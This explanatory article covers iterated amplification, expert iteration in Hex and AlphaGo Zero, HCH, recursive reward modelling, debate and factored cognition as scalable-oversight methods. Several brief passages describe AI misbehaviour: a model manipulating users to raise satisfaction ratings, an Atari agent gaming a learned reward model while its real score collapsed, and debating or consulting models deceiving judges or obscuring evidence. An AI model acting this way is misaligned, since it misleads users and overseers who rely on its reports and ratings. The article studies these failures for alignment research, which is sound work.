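# Iterated amplification and self-play: training a model on its own improved answers

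## The basic loop: improve the answer, imitate it, repeat

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for any person to judge as a whole. A person splits a question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the current model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved model. Self-play is an older technique in which a system learns from games against itself. Researchers have since extended it to language models that write their own practice tasks.

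Iterated amplification and self-play are both versions of a loop that alternates between amplification and distillation. Amplification is any procedure that uses extra calls to a model to get a better answer than one call gives. Distillation is training a model to directly produce the answers that a slower or larger procedure produced. Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to keep powerful AI systems aligned, meaning that they do what their overseers intend. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he described the Go program AlphaGo Zero as a working example of the loop. It is still the best illustration because almost everything in it has an exact definition and a measured result.

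### Prediction, examples and rewards

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters at each position to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate an answer, a program randomly draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce a different answer each time.

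A model that predicts text well does not automatically answer questions well, so developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the prediction objective but train on a chosen set of questions with good answers. This works only if somebody already has those answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't require good answers in advance. The model produces an answer, a person or a program gives it a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. But training can't reinforce a right answer that the model never produces.

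In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability that a system will pick each available action in a given situation. The value of a situation is the average reward the system receives if it follows its policy from there. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The randomness of sampling is also the simplest source of amplification. Researchers measure it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a test on each independent try, its pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Using this gain depends on having a reliable way to identify the correct answer among the ten. Researchers who have one can answer far more problems than the model does in one try, and can then fine-tune the model on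 the answers they identified.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built the loop for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. The apprentice is a neural network that picks a move in a single evaluation. The expert is a tree search, a program that plays out possible continuations before choosing a move, and it uses the apprentice to select which continuations to explore. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert chooses a move for each, and a new apprentice learns to predict those moves. The search then uses the new apprentice, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

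In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect a pair of opposite edges. Anthony and his co-authors used a 9 × 9 board and measured the two halves of the loop separately. For distillation, they trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move with no network inside it. After training on four batches of 100,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without using any lookahead. For amplification, they used the network to guide the search, and the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made the search about half as fast, but this makes little difference to the comparison, because a plain search with twice as many simulations wins only 56% of its games against the original.

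The apprentice's strength depended on what it copied from the search. One version of the network learned to predict the single move that the search chose, and another learned the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. They predicted the chosen move about equally well (with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, respectively), but the network trained on shares played 50 ± 13 Elo points better. Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The shares carry more information. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, a network trained on shares is penalized only slightly for confusing them, so it can use its capacity for positions where the choice is critical.

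The finished system played against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with a good deal of hand-built Hex theory in it. It won 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. A newer version of MoHex was roughly 250 Elo stronger on a larger board but was not available for testing, so Anthony and colleagues claimed only that their system was competitive with the state of the art.

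### One round of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for Go and ran it with about 100,000 times as much training computation, by the Hex team's estimate. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The details below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (*Nature*, October 2017).

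AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, written $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. It takes a board position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move, listed in $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$. This number forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's parameters, $\theta$, start out random, so play in the first games is close to random.

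Before every move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations. At each step it takes the move $a$ with the highest sum $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average forecast over all simulations that have gone through that move so far. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. $U$ is therefore large for moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as visits increase, until the choice depends mostly on $Q$. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search includes the new $v$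 in the average for every move on the path and uses the new $\mathbf{p}$ to guide later simulations from that position.

After 1,600 simulations the program converts the visit counts into move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, with $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ is 1 for the first 30 moves, which keeps the openings varied, and close to 0 after that, so the program plays the most visited move. For example, the network might give the three legal moves in a position probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the second move does well in the search, it might get 1,200 visits and the other two 200 each. At $\tau = 1$ the search probabilities are then 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, so the second move replaces the first as the most likely choice.

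The program moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move in each stored position. Every position goes into the training data as a triple $(s, \boldsymbol{\pi}, z)$, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

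None of the three terms uses human moves. The first penalises wrong forecasts. If the network predicted $v = 0.2$ and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term, the cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving low probability to moves on which the search spent many simulations. In the three-move example it is 1.19 before training, and it would reach its minimum of about 0.74 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. Lowering this term is the distillation step. The third term, the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant ($c = 10^{-4}$), discourages the network from memorising its training positions.

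Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the current best one. It took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of those 400 games.

The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under match conditions, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. That version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had nearly the same design but had started from human data, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

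Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play network beat it within the first day of training. The self-play network rediscovered standard corner sequences and later dropped some of them for variations unknown to professionals. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn, surprisingly late.

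Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero applied the loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. It dropped the 55% test and kept updating one network. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes a later match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

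### How the search gets ahead of the network

The search uses only the rules of Go and the network's output, but the program can still learn from itself because the search applies the network to later positions. If a natural-looking move loses a group of stones six moves later, for example, the network may miss this in the current position but detect it easily once the search has played out those moves. The search also averages many forecasts, so some of their errors cancel, and any simulation that reaches the end of the game returns an exact result.

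Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, gave this a mathematical form. With many simulations the visit shares approach the probabilities $\mathbf{y}$ that maximise

$$\mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{y} - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y})$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ lists the search's value for each move and KL measures how far $\mathbf{y}$ has moved away from the network's own probabilities. The weight $\lambda_N$ falls as the number of simulations $N$ grows. So the search returns the network's policy tilted towards the moves that did well under examination, and the tilt gets steeper with more searching.

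Whether the tilted policy is better depends on how accurate the values are. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines a policy improvement operator as a procedure that, given exact values, returns a policy whose expected reward is at least as high in every situation. With approximate values, a policy that scores better inside the search may not play better. AlphaGo Zero's values are approximate, and they come from the same network that is being trained. The term $(z - v)^2$ corrects them by comparing the network's forecasts with the result of each finished game, which is scored without the network.

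### Where the loop stops

The loop reaches a fixed point when the search returns the same probabilities that the network gave it, in every position that comes up, because the network then has nothing left to learn from the search. Perfect play is one such point. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) proves, for a related family of training methods, that a round of improvement and imitation leaves an optimal policy unchanged. But a loop can also settle on a policy that is far from optimal. A move that gets almost no probability from the network also gets few visits, so the search may never reveal that it is good. This is why AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%.

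The loop can slow down long before it reaches a fixed point, because either the improvement step or the imitation step falls short. According to Anthony and colleagues, the gap between apprentice and expert limits how much a round can add, and the quality of the imitation determines how much of that gap the new apprentice closes. AlphaGo Zero's ratings after 40 days of training show the second limit. The complete program, which combined the network (the apprentice) with search (the expert), was rated 5,185 Elo. The network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, a 2015 program that beat the European champion using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. With a single evaluation per move, the network therefore had about the strength of a search that had beaten a professional. But adding search still raised its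 rating by 2,130 points, and the network was not learning to close that gap, or was doing so only slowly.

The loop can also stop improving short of perfect play, as small games with exact solutions show. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and compared their moves with those of a perfect solver. The players agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves and made mistakes in all 60 games. (The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the disagreements may be slower wins, but sample games also swung between won, drawn and lost positions.) In Chomp, a game of biting squares off a rectangular board, agreement on the 10 × 11 board was 47.4%. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's moves to the training signal without changing the search, agreement in Chomp rose to 100% over full games, but only to 82.9% in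 positions reached by random moves. In Connect Four it rose to 84.9%. At least in Chomp, then, the network could represent much better play than the loop had found, and the bottleneck was the loop's own training signal.

### What the rules of Go provide

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus objected to the title of *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* because the programmers gave the system the rules and a representation suited to the game. His objection seems fair. The paper itself lists what the system was given, including perfect knowledge of the rules during search, a scoring procedure, a grid-shaped input and the symmetries of the board. This list is also useful because it shows what the loop needed from outside.

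The rules of Go helped in three ways. They specified exactly which position follows from each move, so the search could look ahead without error. They determined the winner at the end of each game with negligible effort and no ambiguity. And because Go has two players, the system could play against itself and always have an opponent of its own strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns very little about which moves were better than others. In self-play both sides improve together, so the result keeps depending on the quality of the moves.

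Later systems have shown that some of this is unnecessary. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of the rules during play and searches inside that model, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program without search. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached a level comparable to the original AlphaGo's. Both systems still trained on real games that ended in a real result.

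For most questions people would like to ask an AI system, such as whether a city should build a tram line or whether a 200-page safety case holds up, a program can arrange a model's answers in a tree, but no rules determine what follows from each answer and no final result shows which was right. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, noted that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so even the worst possible network gets a true signal to learn from. A model that answers questions by consulting copies of itself has no equivalent signal. Christiano accepted in the same discussion that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general.

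The gap affects the aim of the training as well as its accuracy. In Go, the whole purpose is to win, so a program that gets better at winning is getting better at what its designers wanted. Christiano wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that elsewhere it is unclear where a reward that tracks what people care about would come from. His proposal replaces tree search with a person's way of breaking up a question, so the training relies on that person's judgement where in Go it relied on the rules.

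## Iterated amplification: answering hard questions through easier ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this proposal into a training procedure and ran it at OpenAI. Their paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, begins with the training signal, meaning the labels, demonstrations or rewards from which a model learns. For some tasks a program can supply this signal, for example by applying the scoring rules of Go. For others a person can, by labelling a photograph or judging whether a simulated car drove well. But nobody has a good way to supply it for tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough information to judge how well an AI system did them.

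Waiting for results doesn't help much. If a city wants to train a model to compare transit designs by their long-term effects, each new data point takes ten years. Developers therefore tend to use a quick measure that roughly tracks the real goal, such as how satisfied users say they are. But the measure can stop tracking the goal when developers train a model hard on it. A model rewarded for high satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate users into giving them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

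Iterated amplification requires less of the person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, says the person needs to be able to split a task into clear smaller parts and do the smallest tasks unaided. For example, the person might split defending a set of servers and routers into how someone might attack the servers, how someone might attack the routers, and how the two attacks might interact. One of the smallest tasks might be deciding whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. A person with both abilities can build up a training signal for the large task without judging it as a whole.

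### One person and several copies of the model

A human expert, $H$, coordinates several copies of a model, $X$, and the combined system is written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. Given a question $Q$, $H$ writes a subquestion $Q_1$ and a copy of $X$ returns an answer $A_1$. $H$ reads this, writes $Q_2$, and continues up to a fixed number $k$ of subquestions. Then $H$ writes the final answer $A$. Training teaches $X$ to produce $A$ from $Q$ without the subquestions.

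For the two transit designs, $H$ might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits further into which routes and groups of passengers each design serves well, how many people will travel and how often the system will break down. To combine the answers, $H$ must decide how to weigh costs today against costs decades from now, and how much risk is acceptable. $X$ learns these decisions from the final answers, and nothing else in the procedure specifies what a good answer is. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the main difference from expert iteration, which has an outside objective such as winning the game.

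The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of $X$ working together do only 10% better than one copy, their answer is still worth imitating. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that are hard to divide among people working at the same time.

A question often comes with a lot of material, such as a hundred-page design document. Christiano and colleagues call this material the context. $H$ doesn't have to read all of it, and can look up small pieces when necessary and leave the rest to the copies of $X$.

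### Four processes running in parallel

It would be far too expensive for $H$ to produce every training example in person. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, $H'$, to predict what $H$ would do. Their system runs four processes at the same time:

1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with the help of $X$. The system stores the full transcript of each one: the question, every subquestion and subanswer, and the final answer.
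2. $H'$ learns from the transcripts to predict both the subquestions that $H$ asks and the final answers that $H$ gives.
3. $H'$ takes the place of $H$ and answers a much larger number of questions with the help of $X$. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. $X$ trains on these pairs of questions and answers by supervised learning.

$H'$ learns only to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because the subanswers it receives change as $X$ improves.

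At the start, $X$ answers at random, so its subanswers are useless. It first learns from the simple questions that $H$ can answer without help. Once $X$ can copy those answers, $H$ can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and $X$ then learns to answer the harder ones too. The answers $X$ learns to imitate therefore change as $X$ improves. To make them more stable, Christiano and colleagues answered the subquestions with a copy of $X$ whose parameters were a running average over about 1,000 training batches.

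### A worked example: permutation powering

One of their test tasks is small enough to do by hand. A permutation $\sigma$ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. $\sigma^k(x)$ is the item reached from $x$ after applying the rule $k$ times. Take eight items and the permutation

$$1 \to 3 \to 5 \to 2 \to 7 \to 1, \qquad 4 \to 6 \to 8 \to 4$$

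Suppose the question is $\sigma^8(1)$. The decomposition that $H$ uses for even exponents is

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big)$$

so $H$ asks for $\sigma^4(1)$, and $X$ answers 7. $H$ then asks for $\sigma^4(7)$, and $X$ answers 2. The final answer is 2, which is also what comes of following the arrows eight times from 1. For an odd exponent, $H$ applies the rule once more at the end. $\sigma^9(1)$ is $\sigma(2)$, or 7.

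$X$ can answer at exponent 4 because it has learned from answers that $H$ (or $H'$) built from two calls at exponent 2. The answers at exponent 2 came from looking up $\sigma$ directly. For example, $\sigma(1)$ is 3 and $\sigma(3)$ is 5, so $\sigma^2(1)$ is 5.

Each training example splits a question only once, and copies of $X$ answer the subquestions directly. Without $X$, answering at exponent 64 would take a tree of 63 copies of $H$, with 64 look-ups at the bottom. The trained $X$ answers in one call. Instead of halving repeatedly, it could learn shortcuts that $H$ never demonstrated. For example, item 1 lies on a cycle of five, so 64 steps from it lead to the same place as 4 steps.

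### How errors grow

A mistake in a subanswer usually spoils the answer that $H$ builds on it. The following calculation illustrates how fast this could add up, with invented numbers. Suppose $X$ gets 0.1% of questions wrong at exponent 2. Suppose also that each doubling of the exponent doubles the error rate, because either of two subanswers can be wrong, and that imperfect imitation adds another 0.1 percentage points each time. If $e_k$ is the percentage of wrong answers at exponent $k$, then

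$$e_{2k} = 2e_k + 0.1$$

| Exponent | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (%) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

After five doublings, one wrong answer in a thousand has become about one in sixteen.

The calculation assumes that a single wrong subanswer always makes the final answer wrong, and that the two subanswers are never wrong together. If their errors are independent, the result at exponent 64 is 6.1%, because both are occasionally wrong at once. If the errors cluster, so that $X$ fails on nearly every question about a few permutations and on almost none about the rest, the error rate grows much more slowly. But the calculation leaves out mistakes by $H'$, and its result depends heavily on the number of subquestions. If an answer needed ten correct subanswers instead of two, the error rate would go from 0.1% to 1.1% to about 11% in two levels.

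Two things could slow or reverse the growth in errors. $H$ can check subanswers against each other or against known facts, and reject those that don't fit. $X$ might also be more accurate than the answers it trains on, if their mistakes are scattered and the correct answers follow a rule it can learn.

The second effect did not show up when Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy for permutation powering. $X$ was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, which was slightly less accurate at each level than $X$ was at the level below. These are the same two losses as in the illustration. They were small enough for the method to work over the experiment's five levels, where exponents went up to 63, but this is little evidence of whether it would work on a question that needs fifty levels. Iterated amplification also has no equivalent of a finished game's result to correct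 the errors at the top.

### The experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks that a computer can solve exactly. This let them hide the correct answers from $X$ during training and check its accuracy against those answers afterwards.

| Task | Question | How $H$ splits it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does $x$ end up after $k$ applications of $\sigma$? | Two questions at half the exponent | 7,000 |
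| Sequential assignments | What is the value of $x$, given a list of definitions such as $x := f(y, z)$? | Find $y$, find $z$, look up $f(y, z)$ | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of $f$ over all six-digit binary strings that match $0{*}{*}1{*}0$? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$ along the arrows of a network? | Find the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
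| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains $x$? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

Each problem had a size, such as the number of items in the permutation. Training started at size 8 and moved up a step whenever $X$ predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data, until the size reached 64. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning, with the same gradual increase in size.

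Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning. It couldn't be expected to do better, since supervised learning had the correct answers from the start. OpenAI explained that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed only between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, $H$. $X$ still trained on a very large number of answered questions, but $H'$ and the copies of $X$ produced the answers. Paying an expert to supply thousands of examples by hand would be a large project, but tens of millions would be impossible. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because predicting how a person splits a real question might require a good language model.

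The saving required about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to both $X$ and $H'$, and $X$ then trains on that answer about 10 times, so generating the data takes roughly as much computation as training on it. A parallel worker generated the data, so the total running time stayed the same.

The result is good evidence that the loop can be stable, because $X$ learned from a target that kept changing, without being given the correct answer to any question above the lowest level.

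### What the experiment simplified

The largest simplification was that $H$ was a hand-written program. It could always split a question, and it split questions of the same kind in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can split realistic tasks, or whether a model can learn the much messier ways people split them. Later experiments with human participants and language models studied this.

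At the lowest level, each task also had a set of basic questions, such as "What is $\sigma(x)$?", which the system always answered correctly without consulting $X$. In the network-security example, the corresponding answers would come from someone reading log files, or from a model trained on that person's answers, and some would be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also chose the training questions carefully, because $X$ has to practise every kind of subquestion that $H$ might ask, as well as the questions that people want answered. If the exponents in training had all been between 32 and 63, $X$ would never have learned the answers for exponents 16 to 31, which $H$ needs to work out the answers for the larger ones. For these tasks, they could pick a distribution of questions in which all the subquestions were reasonably common. For the transit designs, somebody would have to anticipate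 the questions that come up several levels down, in subjects as different as soil conditions and interest rates.

Some recent methods for training language models resemble iterated amplification but still rely on known correct answers. *D-CORE* (2026) describes a model that splits tasks involving software tools into subtasks and then trains on its own recombined reasoning. The model sees a reference solution while splitting each task, and this was the most important factor in splitting tasks successfully. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses subquestions as hints during training so that the model can later answer without them, and its training questions also come with answers. Both methods include the distillation step, since they train a model to do without its subquestions, but neither addresses tasks whose answers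 nobody knows.

### HCH: the idealised limit

If the loop ran until imitation was perfect, $X$ would give the same answer as a person who could consult $X$. As an equation, for every question $Q$,

$$X(Q) = \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)(Q)$$

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes this as the fixed point of the amplification step. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The acronym includes itself because the process is recursive. A person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of whom is a copy of that person with assistants of their own, and so on. If everyone asks ten subquestions and the tree extends five levels below the first person, it contains 111,111 people.

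HCH is useful because it separates the question of whether a huge tree of people would give good answers from the question of whether training gets close enough to the tree for that to matter. The tree consists entirely of humans, so in principle its designers can choose who is in it and how they should work. Hubinger notes that these people could still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. The tree might also be less capable than its size suggests, because some problems may require an insight that nobody can reach by splitting the question, however many people are added.

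The equation alone does not always determine the answers. Suppose $H$ passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back. Then any set of answers satisfies the equation, including nonsense, because each copy repeats the next. The equation does determine the answers if every subquestion is smaller than the question it came from and the smallest questions can be answered directly. Permutation powering meets this condition because the exponent halves each time until only look-ups remain.

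The shortest-path task does not, but $H$ can still improve on $X$'s answers. When asked for the first stop on the way from $x$ to $y$, $H$ asks $X$ the same question, then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a random neighbour of $x$. $H$ rejects any candidate that isn't directly connected to $x$, since it can't be right. If both candidates remain, $H$ asks for their distances to $y$ and keeps the closer one. Repeating the question is harmless here because a random neighbour will sometimes be better than $X$'s current guess, and the comparison lets $H$ keep it. This looks more like AlphaGo Zero's search than like splitting a question into parts.

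No real training run reaches HCH. According to Hubinger, that would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real run produces a network that approximates some of the tree's answers, with errors like those in the table above. The network may also compute those answers differently from the tree.

### Imitating the amplified system or earning its approval

In the 2018 experiment, $X$ learned to predict the amplified system's answers. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification and lists approval-based amplification as a separate proposal. William_S's Alignment Forum post *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019) describes a reward-based version, which aims to find the answer that the amplified overseer rates most highly. $X$ proposes an answer, the overseer rates it with help from copies of the model, and the rating becomes the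 reward in reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used imitation for their experiment but suspected that many important applications would use rewards.

The choice between imitation and reward matters most when $X$ is much less capable than the amplified system. Suppose the amplified system uses thousands of calls to write an intricate plan for a bus network. If $X$ is too small to reproduce the plan, imitation may teach it to write something that looks similar but doesn't work. With a reward, $X$ could get credit for a simpler plan that it can get right. It could also find a better plan than any the amplified system would have written, as long as the overseer can recognise that the plan is better.

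However, a search for the highest rating will also turn up answers with faults that the overseer misses. Under imitation, a misleading answer enters the training data only if the amplified system produces it, however persuasive it is. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from Atari games in which an agent was trained against a fixed reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate the agent's behaviour. The agent's predicted ratings kept rising while its real game score collapsed.

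### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and his co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, a way to use rewards on tasks too hard for a person to judge. A user first trains an agent, $A_1$, on tasks simple enough to judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, which in turn helps judge $A_3$. In their example, the final agent writes a fantasy novel. Assessing every draft would take the user too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user rates the novel using these reports.

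Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, $H$ splits the question, and so has to know how to assemble an answer. In recursive reward modelling the user splits only the evaluation, so someone who doesn't know how to write a novel can still train an agent to write one.

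This depends on an output being easier to evaluate than to produce, which isn't always true. For a yes-or-no question, checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as working out the answer. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If none of the reports on the novel covers whether the ending makes sense, nothing in training prevents the agent from writing a senseless one.

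Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They suggest that several agents could check each other's work, or that developers could train agents specifically to look for mistakes. If the errors stay within bounds and each step preserves what the user intended, people could trust the whole sequence of agents the way mathematicians trust a proof by induction. The second condition is a strong assumption, which a later section examines.

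### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for the same kind of question. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements to a person, who then picks a winner. Developers train the model by self-play, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses climate policy as an example. Testing a plan by following it for 100 years would be too slow for training, and bad advice would do great damage in the meantime. In a debate, the model gets its reward as soon as the person decides, but the winning answer may be wrong.

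Debate depends on true answers being easier to argue for than false ones. Leike and colleagues question whether this holds when the facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge well when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception.

Debate and iterated amplification both use AI systems to help a person with the subquestions behind a hard question. According to Christiano and colleagues, the biggest difference is who answers the subquestions. In iterated amplification, independent copies of $X$ answer them, and these copies are not trained to defend a side. In a debate, the debaters answer them and have an incentive to make their own side look good. Debate guards against misleading answers by rewarding the opponent for exposing them.

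Experiments give this some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, both human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Many of the human judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. These results don't apply directly to iterated amplification, because the copies of $X$ have no assigned answer to defend. But the copies have no opponent either, so if one gives a misleading subanswer, $H$ has to notice it or ask another copy to check.

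## Whether splitting a task helps, and on which tasks

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues already knew how to split every task, for example by halving an exponent. For iterated amplification to work more generally, a person working with several copies of a model has to answer the questions people care about better than one copy alone. Otherwise, the model learns nothing from imitating the combined answer.

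### Christiano's case and Wentworth's objection

Christiano's argument requires splitting a task to help only slightly, since even a small gain is worth imitating and the copies can work one after another. A chain of 100 people working ten minutes each adds up to about 17 hours of work. Its main disadvantage compared with one person working for 17 hours is that each member has to write down what they have understood, and the next has to learn it from the notes. Much of the disagreement is about how much is lost in these handovers.

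John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that people can't factor problems in general. He accepts that some splits work very well, such as production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable products. But iterated amplification splits subproblems again and again, through many levels, and a single subproblem that nobody can split is enough to spoil the final answer. He is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. He also expects HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, to have the same troubles as human organisations, because its members imitate people.

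Defenders of the method replied that groups can do things that individuals can't, and that companies often manage this by dividing the work. Each extra employee may add less than the one before, but still adds a meaningful amount. The comparison with organisations also seems weaker than it first appears, because copies of one person have no careers to advance and no rival departments.

These replies show that splitting often works, which Wentworth accepts, but they don't answer his point about the one bad subproblem. Christiano's tolerance for inefficiency doesn't answer it either, because if ten copies do no better than one on some subproblem, the next round starts where the last one did. It does help if the model can already answer that subproblem without splitting it. Language models learn many abilities from their initial training on text, without anyone building them up from subquestions.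 So people only need to be able to split a question down to the level at which the model is reliable, and that level rises as models improve.

### People who saw only part of a problem

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied whether a group can do complex thinking when each member sees only a small part of the problem. It called this factored cognition. Its project overview, *Factored Cognition*, lists several tools, including Mosaic, a prototype web app in which people split questions recursively and pass along pointers to other material. It also lists relay programming, in which programmers take short turns at a puzzle, each continuing the previous one's work.

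In a typical puzzle, the task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. For example, the digits of 41,063,625 (345³) can be rearranged into two other cubes, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125. The puzzle becomes easy once someone thinks of sorting the digits. All three of these cubes become 01234566, so a program can sort the digits of each cube in turn and look for a string that comes up five times. Every remaining step then fits into a ten-minute turn. A team that misses the idea may pass on increasingly careful notes about trying all the arrangements, and a 12-digit number can have 479 million of them. This is a small case of Wentworth's worry, because the split is obvious after the insight and doesn't help anyone reach it.

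*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a similar attempt with mathematics. The groups found the problems hard, but the organiser couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software, and drew no larger conclusion. That seems right, because a failure by a few people with new software is weak evidence against factored cognition, though a success would have been good evidence for it. Ought hoped for much larger trees, with programs making some of the splits.

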